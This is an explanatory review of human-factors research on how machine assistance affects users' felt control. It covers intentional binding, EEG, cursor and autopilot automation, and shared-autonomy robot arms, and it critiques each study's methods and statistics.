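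*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* provides some evidence on the other side, from people who acted jointly with a partner. Comparisons between conditions showed no convincing binding, but participants who said they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter time estimates than those who said they hadn't. This difference appeared when the partner was a person but not when it was a computer, so it is little help to researchers who want to use binding to study assistants.

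### Control and the rest of the user's experience

Designers want to know whether a difference in binding matters to users. Bergström and colleagues had 42 people play their game for three minutes with each of the three inputs. Flying saucers crossed the screen, and players had one shot at each.

Players hit about 92% of the targets with both the skin and the touchpad. They rated the skin higher on all three control questions, by 0.43 to 0.75 standard deviations, which matches the difference in binding. But they did not rate the skin higher than the button on any control question, although binding had been much stronger with the skin. They reported a higher degree of control with the button, by 0.40 standard deviations, and hit 96% of the targets with it, or about three fewer misses per game.

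Bergström and colleagues suggest that the immediate feeling of agency influences ratings, but that visible differences in performance can outweigh it. That is plausible, but the evidence consists only of average scores for three devices. Different groups took part in the binding experiment and the game, so nobody could check whether the individuals with the strongest binding also felt most in control. Players also found the skin far more captivating and creative than either of the other two devices, and they may have rated their control generously because they enjoyed using something new.

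An assistant makes this problem worse because it changes both the user's performance and their share of the work. Users might rate their control higher because they succeed more often, even if their immediate feeling of control has weakened. A fairer test would compare two assistants that produce equally good results but leave different amounts of the work to the user.

### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It could in principle track a person's sense of agency throughout a task without interrupting them. Villa and colleagues tested the idea on existing EEG recordings of 27 people who had played a card game with and without what they believed was AI assistance.

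Players turned over cards to win points and tried to avoid cards that lost points. The experimenters told them that in one condition a system was reading their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their vision, and that in the other the system was off. There was no system, and the experimenters had fixed the order of winning and losing cards. Afterwards, 14 people said they had fully believed in the system and 11 reported minor suspicions. On average, players rated how much the system had improved their performance at 4.11 out of 7, barely above the midpoint.

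The analysis covered alpha waves (8–12 Hz), which are unrelated to the alpha of shared control, and low-beta waves (12–15 Hz). Both were slightly stronger when people thought they had help. The difference between winning and losing cards was about ten times as large as the difference between thinking they had help and not for alpha waves, and about six times as large for low-beta waves.

Villa and colleagues interpret the effect of supposed help as a loss of agency. But they also cite an experiment on hand movements that linked a stronger sense of agency to more alpha and beta power, which would suggest a gain. In their discussion, they describe power as lower with assistance, contrary to their own results. They didn't ask players how much control they felt, because the question might have drawn attention to what they were studying, so the brain activity can't be compared with players' ratings.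 Attention, mental effort and fatigue can also change alpha waves. Their experiment suggests that believing in an assistant can alter brain activity even when the assistant does nothing, but it doesn't establish that the change reflects felt control.

### Measuring control during a longer task

Researchers can't use the Libet clock to measure the feeling of control while someone writes an email with an assistant, because the task takes minutes and involves hundreds of keystrokes. Bergström and colleagues note that the method needs isolated actions, such as single button presses, and regularly takes more than 20 minutes per condition, during which people must watch the clock closely.

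Interval estimation might work for the moment when a writer accepts a suggestion. After the writer presses a key, the text could appear following a short, varying delay, and the writer would estimate its length. For comparison, the system would have to insert some suggestions without a keypress. But this would only measure how strongly the writer connects the keypress with the text's appearance. A writer can feel in full control of pressing the key without feeling that they chose the sentence. The delays and questions would also disrupt the writing.

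EEG would interrupt the writer less, but researchers would first have to compare it with ratings to show that it tracks felt control in this kind of task. When someone uses a joystick, software can also record how far the machine's command diverges from the user's, but a writer gives no continuous command to compare with a suggestion.

That leaves ratings as the most practical measure for now. A rating at the end of a session depends on memory and probably on how well the text turned out. Asking after every suggestion would catch changes as they happen, but it would make writers think about control far more than usual. Asking after a small random sample of suggestions is a reasonable compromise. Separate questions could cover control over the software, over what to say and over the wording, since an assistant may affect each differently. To measure whether the finished text feels like the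 writer's own, researchers use questionnaires on psychological ownership.

Experimenters can also test how much the ratings depend on what writers believe about the source of the help. They could give two groups the same suggestions, but tell one group that an AI wrote them and the other that a person did. Any difference in ratings would then come from that belief.

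## Experiments with cursors and autopilots

In 2012, two teams used intentional binding to test whether help from a machine weakens people's feeling of control. Coyle and colleagues used a mouse pointer, and Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues used an aircraft simulator (*Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, 2012). Both teams found that the feeling of control weakened. In later experiments, people who continuously steered a dot or a cursor often reported more control with help than without it. All these experiments were small, and they differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell which differences matter.

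### Pointing at a target

Coyle and colleagues tested four levels of pointer gravity. The main setting controlled how far the software could move the pointer toward the nearest target each time the mouse reported a new position. With mild and medium help, the software acted only while the person was moving the mouse. With high help, the pointer moved all the way to the target once it left the start area, even if the person stopped moving the mouse. The person then clicked, heard a beep 150, 400 or 700 ms later, and estimated the delay. Twenty-four people did this 36 times at each level, each with the levels in a different order.

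| Help | Gravity setting | Mean error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −16.78 ms |
| Mild | 3 | −16.32 ms |
| Medium | 6 | 9.93 ms |
| High | 9 | 4.53 ms |

A lower value means more binding. The estimates rose by about 26 ms between mild and medium help, which is 6% of the average delay. No other difference between neighbouring levels was significant, and Coyle and colleagues reported no tests of the other pairs. They suggested that a computer may be able to help people up to a tipping point without any noticeable loss of control.

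The evidence for a tipping point is weak. The overall test across the four levels of help gave p = 0.05, right at the usual threshold. Binding was also no weaker with high help than with medium help. If it tracked the user's share of the movement, it should have been weakest with high help, when people did little more than start the movement and click.

If the effect is real, though, it is surprising, because people clicked for themselves at every level of assistance and the beep always followed the click. The software changed only how the pointer got to the target, so something about that movement must have affected how closely people connected the click with the beep.

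The experiment tested only accurate help. Coyle and colleagues designed the task so that the computer was extremely unlikely to guess the wrong target. The two targets were 810 pixels to either side of the start, so the first movement of the hand showed which one a person was aiming for. They also told people that the targets were equivalent, so nobody had a reason to care which one they hit.

### Handing over to an autopilot

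Berberian and colleagues recruited 13 people from the French aerospace lab who had no particular expertise in flying. They watched an aircraft follow its planned path until another aircraft got in the way. Resolving the conflict meant choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. The simulator always detected the conflict, and the experimenters automated the other steps one at a time.

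| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Machine | Person | Person |
| 3 | Machine | Machine | Person |
| 4 | Machine | Machine | Machine |

After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and people estimated how long the delay had been. After nine trials at each level, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With every step the machine took over, the estimates got longer, which means less binding, and the ratings fell.

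At level 4 people only watched, so a low rating was correct, and they had no action of their own to bind to anything. The other three levels are more interesting because the person pressed the button in all of them, and the press and the message were the same each time. People still judged the delay as longer when the machine had chosen the heading, and longer still when it had also set it, so what happened before the final press mattered, as it did with the pointer.

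The effect of automation did not appear at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding works within a time window that suits the task, just as rats learn best to avoid a food when illness follows at a delay that fits their digestion. That could be right, but nobody predicted it, and each person gave only three estimates for each combination of automation level and delay.

Berberian and colleagues also report that binding was closely related to the ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84 between estimated delays and ratings. Each person's correlation is calculated from four pairs of averages, one for each level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily as automation increases will correlate strongly, even if they don't measure the same feeling.

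### Help that raises felt control

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a dot that never stopped moving. The students turned it with the arrow keys and tried to get it into a square in a corner of the screen as quickly as possible. The dot responded to each key press after 100, 400 or 700 ms, and the longer delays made it hard to steer. In half of the trials, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer helped by ignoring any key press that would have turned it away.

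The assistance discarded 31.5% of key presses at the shortest delay and 50.4% at the longest. Only one student noticed that this happened when the dot was heading for the square. At delays of 400 and 700 ms, students reached the square faster with assistance and rated their control higher. At 100 ms, assistance made no significant difference to either.

Wen and colleagues concluded that when people can't easily tell what each key press does, they infer control from success. In their statistical model, better performance accounted for the whole effect of help on the ratings. But they didn't vary performance separately from help, so the model can't prove that success caused the change in ratings. Success also wasn't the only influence on the ratings, because students with help at 400 ms did at least about as well as they did alone at 100 ms but still rated their control lower.

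According to Wen and colleagues, the help cut students' actual control by about 42%, the average share of key presses that had no effect. But the students wanted to reach the square, and the program helped them do it, so their control over the outcome probably increased. However, the experimenters had built this goal into the program, so the program didn't infer it. If a student had wanted to steer to another corner, many of their key presses would have done nothing.

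Inoue, Takeda and Kimura repeated the experiment in 2017 but told participants they were being helped. Participants still felt more in control, according to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review by Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019).

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in much finer steps. People used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably and kept changing its width. The computer shifted the cursor toward the centre by a fixed percentage of the remaining distance:

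cursor = a × centre of the bar + (1 − a) × position set by the joystick

This is the blending rule of shared autonomy, with *a* in place of alpha. At *a* = 0.33, a cursor that the joystick had moved 100 pixels from the centre appeared 67 pixels from it. Negative values of *a* moved the cursor further from the centre. Ueda and colleagues didn't tell participants about the automation, and the cursor vanished if anyone stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so people kept steering even when steering had no effect. They ran two experiments with 30 people each. After each trial, people rated how much control they had had over the cursor.

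| Level of automation | Control rating, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| −66% | Lower |
| −33% | No significant difference |
| 33% | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference |
| 95% | Lower |
| 100% | Lower |

Ueda and colleagues describe felt control as increasing with automation and declining once automation exceeds 90%. The comparisons support a slightly weaker claim, that felt control rose with a little automation, stayed near its unassisted level over a wide range, and fell below that level somewhere between 90% and 95%.

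That result is still remarkable because the joystick did so little at 90%. To hold the cursor 200 pixels to the left of the centre, participants would have had to move the joystick as if for 2,000 pixels, on a screen 2,560 pixels wide. They had a tenth of their unassisted control over the cursor's distance from the centre, but felt about as much in control as before. They had been told to stay on the centre, so they had no reason to test how much control they had lost.

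Ueda and colleagues think people's sense of control finally fell because the gap between what they did with the joystick and what they saw became too large to ignore. If so, the turning point should vary with the machine. They suggest it might be even higher than 90% for a tanker, which responds so slowly that its operator can't easily predict the result of a command.

### Help that is often wrong

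Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, found that felt control, as measured by binding, was stronger when the assistant made more mistakes, though mistakes might be expected to weaken it. They analysed data from 34 of their participants, who judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. Participants then estimated the delay between the key press and a sound that followed. On some trials they chose the key themselves, and on others they had to press the key the system had marked. Depending on the block, the system was less accurate than people usually were, about as accurate, or more accurate. On half of the trials, it also displayed its confidence in each answer.

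Binding was strongest with the least accurate system. On average, people underestimated the delay by 159 ms with that system and by 127 ms with the most accurate one. The difference came from trials in which the system displayed its confidence, where the averages were 184 and 121 ms. When it displayed nothing, its accuracy made no significant difference.

Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted that a less reliable system would strengthen binding. They reasoned that people put more effort into a task when they can't rely on the assistant, and that this effort makes them feel more in control. A display of confidence, on this account, helps people see when effort is needed. But the researchers didn't measure effort directly, and they deliberately left out ratings of control because people might adjust such answers afterwards. Binding in this task may therefore have reflected how hard people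 were concentrating and had little to do with how much control they felt. People also rated the most accurate system as the most useful, at 67 on a scale that appears to run to 100, compared with 45 for the least accurate.

### Does it matter who makes the choice?

| Experiment | What the machine did | Did people know? | Measure | Effect of help on felt control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and colleagues | Moved the pointer to the chosen target | They noticed | Binding | None when mild, lower when medium |
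| Berberian and colleagues | Chose, set and engaged the heading | Yes | Binding and ratings | Lower |
| Wen and colleagues (2015) | Ignored wrong key presses | Almost nobody | Ratings | Higher at longer delays |
| Inoue and colleagues | Ignored wrong key presses | Yes | Ratings | Higher |
| Ueda and colleagues | Shifted the cursor toward the target | Nobody told them | Ratings | Higher at 33%, lower from 95% |
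| Vantrepotte and colleagues | Chose the key | Yes | Binding | None, or higher |

Berberian and colleagues' autopilot took over a decision, whereas the programs that increased people's sense of control only helped them do something they had already set out to do. Perhaps automating a choice reduces the sense of control more than automating its execution does.

The best support for this hypothesis comes from Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. In their second experiment, 47 people played an online game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. In one condition, they pressed an arrow key, the computer spoke that direction aloud, and the ghost moved. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The computer moved the ghost in both conditions, so the only difference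 was who chose the direction. People mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had chosen, even if its choice won them points. Binding didn't differ between the two conditions.

In part, these ratings were simply accurate, like those of people watching an autopilot. A computer that picks at random is also a poor stand-in for one that infers what the user wants. If the computer had guessed right every time, the ghost would have moved exactly as it did with the arrow keys, and people might have claimed the choice as their own.

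Didion and colleagues also conclude that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the ghost's movement, because the interval between the spoken word and the movement showed no binding. This doesn't follow. Before the analysis, they subtracted the part of each error that the length of the interval predicted. If they fitted a single regression to all the trials, as seems likely, the remaining errors average about zero overall. The result for the interval between the key press and the spoken word was −42 ms, so the result for the interval between the word and the movement had to be above zero, whether or not that interval also contained some binding.

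Other results don't fit the hypothesis. In the pointer experiment, the person chose the target, and binding still fell. In Vantrepotte and colleagues' experiment, participants always carried out the action, but binding was no weaker when the system made the choice. When the system chose and displayed no confidence, binding was stronger, with people underestimating the delay by 156 ms, compared with 121 ms when they chose freely. This may be because the task had a right answer, so people had no personal preference to give up. Orders from another person seem to have a different effect. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who acted under coercive instructions had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely.

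How the machine carries out the action can also affect users' sense of control. In their 2019 review, Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators of a remote-controlled construction machine kept nearly all of their sense of control when the system blended its ideal path with theirs. They lost much of it when the system's help was directed at the goal instead. The reviewers attribute this loss to poor feedback about the movement along the way.

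Berberian and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of losing the choice from the effect of losing its execution, because the machine always took over deciding before it took over anything else. At no level of automation did the person choose a heading and the machine do the rest, which is how intent-inferring assistance is supposed to work. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would have either the person or the machine choose and either one carry out the choice, with the same success rate in all four combinations.

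### Knowing about the help and catching it in the act

Inoue and colleagues' result and the pointer experiment both count against Wegner's view that knowing about a computer's help weakens felt control. In the pointer experiment, participants' comments suggested that they could tell even mild help from none, yet binding was just as strong with mild help as without any.

People may feel less in control when they notice a particular intervention. Wen and colleagues describe a driving simulator that steered only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers reported less control than in manual driving, probably because they could easily feel the system intervene. In *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, a robotic device tightened a user's grip when an object began to slip. This lowered the sense of agency, but by less when the device waited 400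 or 500 ms, about as long as users took to react themselves. With those delays, a few people reported high agency and didn't notice any help, perhaps because they took the device's movement for their own.

The dot experiment gave a different result when people were watching for problems. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama used nearly the same task and the same kind of help, but asked people after each trial whether the dot had responded late. More than half of the 16 people they analysed noticed that some key presses had no effect. At most of the shorter delays, participants rated their agency lower with help than without it, even where the help made them faster.

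Wen and colleagues suggest that watching for delays made people give more weight to what each key press did and less to their success. But they had also changed the question from how far the dot was under the person's control, in 2015, to how far the key presses had caused it to turn. They also told people to give a lower rating whenever they realised that some key presses hadn't worked, which largely determined the ratings. So the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from attention.

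Signs of influence can also make people feel more in control when they know they have very little influence. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) had people press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal, and told them that on some trials the circle would stop by itself whatever they did. It did so on 86% of trials. On those trials, people felt more control when the circle flashed white as they pressed the key, although the flash had nothing to do with stopping it. A designer could use the same trick in an automated car. Pagliari and colleagues think such illusions may help keep operators engaged, but accept that they raise ethical questions.

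### Seeing oneself succeed

Whether the help visibly improves people's results explains more of the disagreement between these experiments than who chooses the action or who knows about the help. In the dot experiment, ratings of control rose only at the delays where help improved performance. In the pointer experiment, people presumably hit most targets without help, so the software had few misses to prevent. Berberian and colleagues didn't report how often each level of automation resolved the flight conflict, and their participants may have done well at every level.

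Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, varied success while changing almost nothing else. People steered a dot past obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue, and a trial counted as a success or a failure depending on the target's colour when the dot arrived. The steering was practically the same either way, but people rated their control higher after successes. Since they learned the outcome only after steering, it must have changed their judgement of control in retrospect.

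Success doesn't always outweigh other influences on the sense of control, though. Above 90% automation, Ueda and colleagues' participants' ratings of their own performance kept rising while their ratings of control fell. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), more automation of a robot arm improved performance but reduced users' sense of control. Success seems to affect that sense most when people can't easily see what their own actions contributed.

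### Whether the measures explain the conflict

All the increases in the continuous tasks were in ratings, and both losses reported in 2012 were in binding. A simple explanation, perhaps too simple, would be that ratings follow success while binding follows the person's share of the work.

The evidence doesn't support such a neat division. Berberian and colleagues found that ratings fell along with binding, and Vantrepotte and colleagues found stronger binding in some conditions where the system chose. The dot experiment in which people watched for delays is even harder to explain this way. With help, people were less likely to notice a delay of 480 ms, so their key presses and the dot's turns seemed more closely connected. That is similar to stronger binding, but help lowered the ratings overall. The less direct measure therefore improved with performance while the rating didn't, which is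 the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

In a 2019 review, Wen and colleagues warned that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel about the same in all of them. This could have exaggerated the differences between levels in the autopilot study, where the four levels were obvious and each got a single rating. It is less of a concern for Ueda and colleagues' study, because they mixed their levels at random and found no significant differences across much of the range.

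Neither Wen and colleagues (2015) nor Ueda and colleagues measured binding. To separate the two measures properly, researchers would need to record both in a task where help clearly improves performance.

### When the machine gets the goal wrong

In nearly all of these experiments, the machine was either given the goal from the start or could infer it with little chance of error. In 2012, Coyle and colleagues proposed testing what happens when a system misinterprets the user's intention, and how long people then take to recover their sense of control. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this with a cursor or an autopilot, though several come close.

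Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, had people aim at areas on a screen and then altered the result they saw. Felt control depended only on whether the result matched the goal, regardless of whether the person had made the right movement to reach it. If this holds for assistants, people should feel in control when software corrects a badly aimed movement, but not when it diverts a well-aimed one to another target.

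An older experiment suggests that the steps between an action and its outcome matter too. Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), in *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, taught people which of two finger movements produced which of two tones. Later, each finger movement also set off a robot hand, which moved either the same finger or a different one. Binding was stronger for the expected tone than for the unexpected one, but only if the robot hand had moved the same finger. The two experiments used different measures and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other.

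People may also judge their control differently once they have missed a goal. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* cites a task with several agents in which people who reached their goal rated their agency without regard to how well they had moved, while those who missed it relied more on whether what they saw matched what they had done. An assistant's wrong guess would then make people consider how much of the movement had been theirs, which they had no reason to do while things were going well.

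Wen and colleagues review an experiment with similar results, in which one person decided on a joint action and the other followed. Both had a strong sense of agency when they wanted the same thing, but when they wanted different things, the follower's was weak while the decider's remained strong. A user whose pointer drifts to the wrong target is in the follower's position. Ueda and colleagues' negative levels of automation give only a rough idea of how much control such a user would feel they had lost, because they made people's errors larger but never took them to a different goal. Felt control fell clearly at −66% but not significantly at −33%.

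Experimenters could easily adapt the pointer task by telling people which target to hit and making the software pull toward the other one on one trial in ten. Ratings after the wrong pulls would show how much less control people feel, and ratings on the next few trials would show how long the loss lasts. In a harder version, people would choose the target themselves, and the wrong pull would be gentle enough that they sometimes gave in to it. The experimenters could then ask which target they had wanted, and some who gave in might name the one they hit.

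## Robot arms steered jointly by user and machine

Many users of robot arms can't pick up a cup without one, whereas nearly everyone in the cursor experiments could have managed the task alone. The arm is hard to control because its gripper moves in three directions and turns about three axes, but a joystick for someone with little hand function has only two axes. The user therefore has to switch between modes that each control one or two of the movements. The arm in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) needed four modes. One man in a study of feeding robots, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), said he would need about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit with an unassisted arm and bring it to his mouth.

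Early experiments suggested that such users don't always want as much help as they can get, although some of the results are weaker than later papers imply.

### Turning down help

*How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which ten people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for an hour or two a week over three weeks. Some steered the gripper themselves. The others clicked on an object in the gripper's camera view, and the arm moved to it and grasped it. By the end, both groups took about as long to complete a task. The people who clicked put in much less effort but were not correspondingly more satisfied. An earlier report on the study, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues), gives scores for the device's effect on competence, adaptability and self-esteem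 on a scale from −3 to 3. People who steered averaged 2.19 and people who clicked averaged 2.00.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, cite this work as showing that users preferred a manual mode. But each participant used only one mode, and Kim and colleagues reported no significance test for the difference of 0.19. They also found that, among people who clicked, satisfaction fell steeply as the number of clicks they needed rose (r = −0.90). Among people who steered, the relationship was weak and not significant (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues concluded that users tolerate a decline in their own performance better than a decline in the machine's, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study split ten people between two groups.

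Dragan and Srinivasa's own experiment deliberately included wrong predictions of the user's goal. Eight students steered a robot arm by moving their own arms and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. The robot headed either for that object or for whichever one was closer, which at first was the wrong one. A timid version gave more help as the arm neared the predicted object but never took over completely. An aggressive version took over as soon as its confidence in the prediction passed a threshold.

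All eight students preferred the aggressive version when the task was hard and the robot was right. When the robot was wrong, they clearly preferred the timid version, which was also faster. Opinions split on easy tasks when the robot was right. Some students chose the timid version even though it took slightly longer, because they felt more in control. They also said that once they had seen the robot make a mistake, they didn't trust the aggressive version and couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. In their 2013 article, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the blend should also depend on the individual user.

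Gopinath and colleagues let people choose how much a robot arm helped them. Seventeen people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels of help. They then asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied, which took about ten minutes on average. Each person did this for two tasks, making 34 rounds. In most rounds, people gave up little or no time compared with the maximum help they had already tried, but in seven they settled on a setting that was clearly slower. In 14, they had to switch modes more often than with maximum help.

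In the second round, the injured participants on average asked for more help than they had chosen the first time, while the uninjured ones asked for less, even though having less help made them slower. Only four participants had injuries, but the result is a reason for caution about experiments on students. People who can use their own hands may treat steering a robot arm as a challenge, and they have less to gain from the help.

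The degree of disability also mattered in the feeding study, where ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from a robot's fork. In the least autonomous version, the user chose how the fork should pierce the fruit, how it should approach the mouth, and when. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. People's ratings of their control over the meal did not differ significantly between versions. However, the six people with greater limitations gave higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four did. One of the six disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command, then let the robot decide everything except its speed.

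Even the least autonomous version of the robot did all the moving, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues were varying how many choices the user made. The robot may give people who normally rely on someone else to feed them a greater sense of control, even if they make very few of those choices. In another part of the study, where participants chose only the food and the robot did the rest, one participant spoke of "a remarkable amount of independence". That person was probably comparing the robot with a caregiver.

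### Five levels of help

None of these experiments measured users' sense of control while varying how much the robot changed their movements. The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* states that studies consistently find shared autonomy preserves the user's sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) found otherwise in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*.

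Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The joystick controlled the arm's speed, and the arm moved only while the person was using it. The software blended the person's chosen direction with its own, giving its own a weight, alpha, of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At alpha = 1, any push on the joystick sent the gripper straight toward the can, so the person controlled only when and how fast it moved. After trying each level, people rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will.

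Ratings on all four statements fell as alpha rose, and the fall came in the middle of the range. Ratings differed significantly between every pair of levels except 0 and 0.25, and 0.75 and 1. The robot had the can's location from the start, and no other object could be mistaken for the target. People therefore felt less in control even though the robot never had to infer what they wanted.

Collier and colleagues also found that higher agency ratings correlated with longer, less efficient gripper paths (r = 0.52), which they describe as a possible trade-off between performance and the sense of agency. Their calculation treats 120 ratings as independent, although 24 people gave five each, so the p-value of about one in a billion is not believable. The correlation may well be real, since 24 independent points with r = 0.52 would still give a p-value of about 0.01.

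This correlation is harder to interpret, because more help both straightens the path and lowers the ratings. The two would be correlated even if path length had no effect on how people felt. It seems unlikely that someone who learns to steer straighter without help would feel less in control, and the result doesn't show whether they would. Collier and colleagues note that some grasps with a high alpha combined a nearly straight path with a rating above the neutral point.

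In a second part, participants set alpha themselves with a dial while grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average alpha was at or near 0.5 in 54% of the 192 trials. But the dial always started at 0.5, and in two thirds of trials participants did not move it after the trial began. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased people and that using the dial while steering may have been too much effort. Trials with averages away from 0.5 are better evidence of what people wanted. The average was near 1 in about 20% of trials, compared with 5% at 0. Participants had felt less in control at high levels of help, but some still chose full help.

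The participants were volunteers from a university's research pool who did not need such an arm, and more than 80% were aged 30 or under. Collier and colleagues caution that people with disabilities may experience agency differently. Uninjured people in Gopinath and colleagues' study asked for less help, which is another reason not to apply the result directly to users with disabilities.

### How far the arm departs from the command

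An alpha of 0.75 might completely change where the arm goes or hardly affect it, depending on what the robot is trying to do. Collier and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the disagreement angle, which is the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction in which the arm moved:

$$\theta_d = \operatorname{arctan2}\big(\lVert a_{\text{output}} \times a_{\text{user}} \rVert,\; a_{\text{output}} \cdot a_{\text{user}}\big)$$

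a_user is the user's command, and a_output is the command the arm carries out after blending. The angle between them is 0° when the arm moves exactly in the direction the user pushes and 180° when it moves in the opposite direction.

Suppose the user pushes straight ahead, the robot's command points 20° to the left, both commands have size 1, and alpha is 0.75. The blended command has a forward part of 0.25 + 0.75 × cos 20° = 0.955 and a leftward part of 0.75 × sin 20° = 0.257, so the arm moves about 15° to the left of where the user pushed. If the robot's command points 90° to the left, the forward part is 0.25 and the leftward part is 0.75, so the arm moves about 72° to the left.

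| Alpha | Disagreement if the robot's command is 20° from the user's | Disagreement if it is 90° from the user's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5° | 18° |
| 0.5 | 10° | 45° |
| 0.75 | 15° | 72° |
| 1 | 20° | 90° |

A robot with a quarter of the control can overrule its user more (18°) than a robot with three quarters (15°), so alpha alone doesn't determine how much the user feels the robot's influence. Someone who already steers almost straight at the can will barely notice an alpha of 0.75, but someone who wants to go around a glass first will notice it at once.

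In the experiment, when the average disagreement angle was large, participants mostly rated their agency below the neutral point. Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could compute the angle continuously and adjust its help to maintain the user's sense of agency. They base this on the comparator model and assume that users expect the arm to go where they push. They think the angle may reflect only the feeling of agency and not the judgement, but their only evidence comes from ratings, which are judgements. As with pointer gravity, practice might also make the same angle feel normal.

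The angle also doesn't measure interference that changes only the arm's speed. Suppose alpha is 0.25 and the robot's command is equal and opposite to the user's. The blended command is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, still in the user's direction, so the angle is zero even though the robot has halved the user's speed. This couldn't happen in the experiment, because the joystick alone set the speed, but it could with an arm that also blends speed.

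A small angle also doesn't prove that the user actually controlled the arm. At alpha = 1, a user who pushes straight toward the can gets an angle of zero, even though the arm would have gone to the can whichever way they pushed.

### Why felt control fell with the arm and rose with the cursor

Ueda and colleagues found that people who tracked a moving bar felt about as much in control with 66% automation as with none, and more in control with 33%. People using the robot arm already felt less in control at 50%. Several differences between the tasks could explain this, probably in combination.

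Help made the tracking tasks noticeably easier, for instance when the dot in Wen and colleagues' study responded late. The robot arm moved at no more than 10 cm per second toward a stationary can, so most people could presumably have lined it up alone. The help shortened the arm's path but gave people little extra success to take credit for.

Success can't fully explain users' sense of control. Players in Aronson and Short's bubble game scored highest under guided autonomy, which let them influence the ball only indirectly. But when asked about their strategies, only four of the 24 described actively controlling the ball, compared with 15 when they had no help. Ten described pressing keys more or less at random, and one mentioned "mashing the arrow keys".

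A second difference is what the help did to each command. When Ueda and colleagues' participants moved the joystick left, the cursor still moved left, but less than it would have without help. Wen and colleagues' program ignored unhelpful key presses, so the dot carried on as before. The robot arm and guided autonomy instead turned commands into movements in another direction. A comparator should register a redirected movement more readily than a weakened one, especially when the person can watch a slow arm head somewhere else. This would explain why players of the bubble game felt so little control despite their success. An experiment with a single robot arm could test this by comparing help that slows movements away from the can with help that turns them toward it.

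Paying attention to the robot's help may also have lowered participants' agency ratings. Collier and colleagues had explained what alpha meant, and they collected the ratings during a test in which people did two grasps and said which had involved more help, so participants were looking for the robot's influence when they rated their own. Most could tell the grasps apart when the levels differed by 0.2 or more. Help also lowered ratings in the dot experiment where people watched for late responses. Someone using an arm to eat lunch at home is thinking mostly about the meal and might give higher ratings with the same help.

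### Help that pulls the wrong way

People feel some kinds of assistance in their own hand. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020), 22 people held a motorised handle and moved a cursor to one of three targets. Shortly after they started, the motor pushed the handle toward the correct target, pushed it toward a wrong one, or did nothing. The push lasted 0.3 seconds and peaked at 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The cursor followed the hand after a delay, which people estimated. A larger underestimate would indicate more binding. They rated their agency after 135 trials with each kind of push.

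| Push | Agency rating (0 to 1) | Average underestimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 56 ms |
| Toward the correct target | 0.68 | 78 ms |
| Toward a wrong target | 0.56 | 47 ms |

Endo and colleagues found that people rated their agency highest when the machine did nothing. Ratings were higher with appropriate assistance than with wrong pushes, but this difference fell just short of significance. The summary's claim that people experienced stronger agency when the machine assisted them appropriately is therefore true only in comparison with wrong pushes. The kind of push had no significant overall effect on binding, though it appeared to matter at the two shorter delays.

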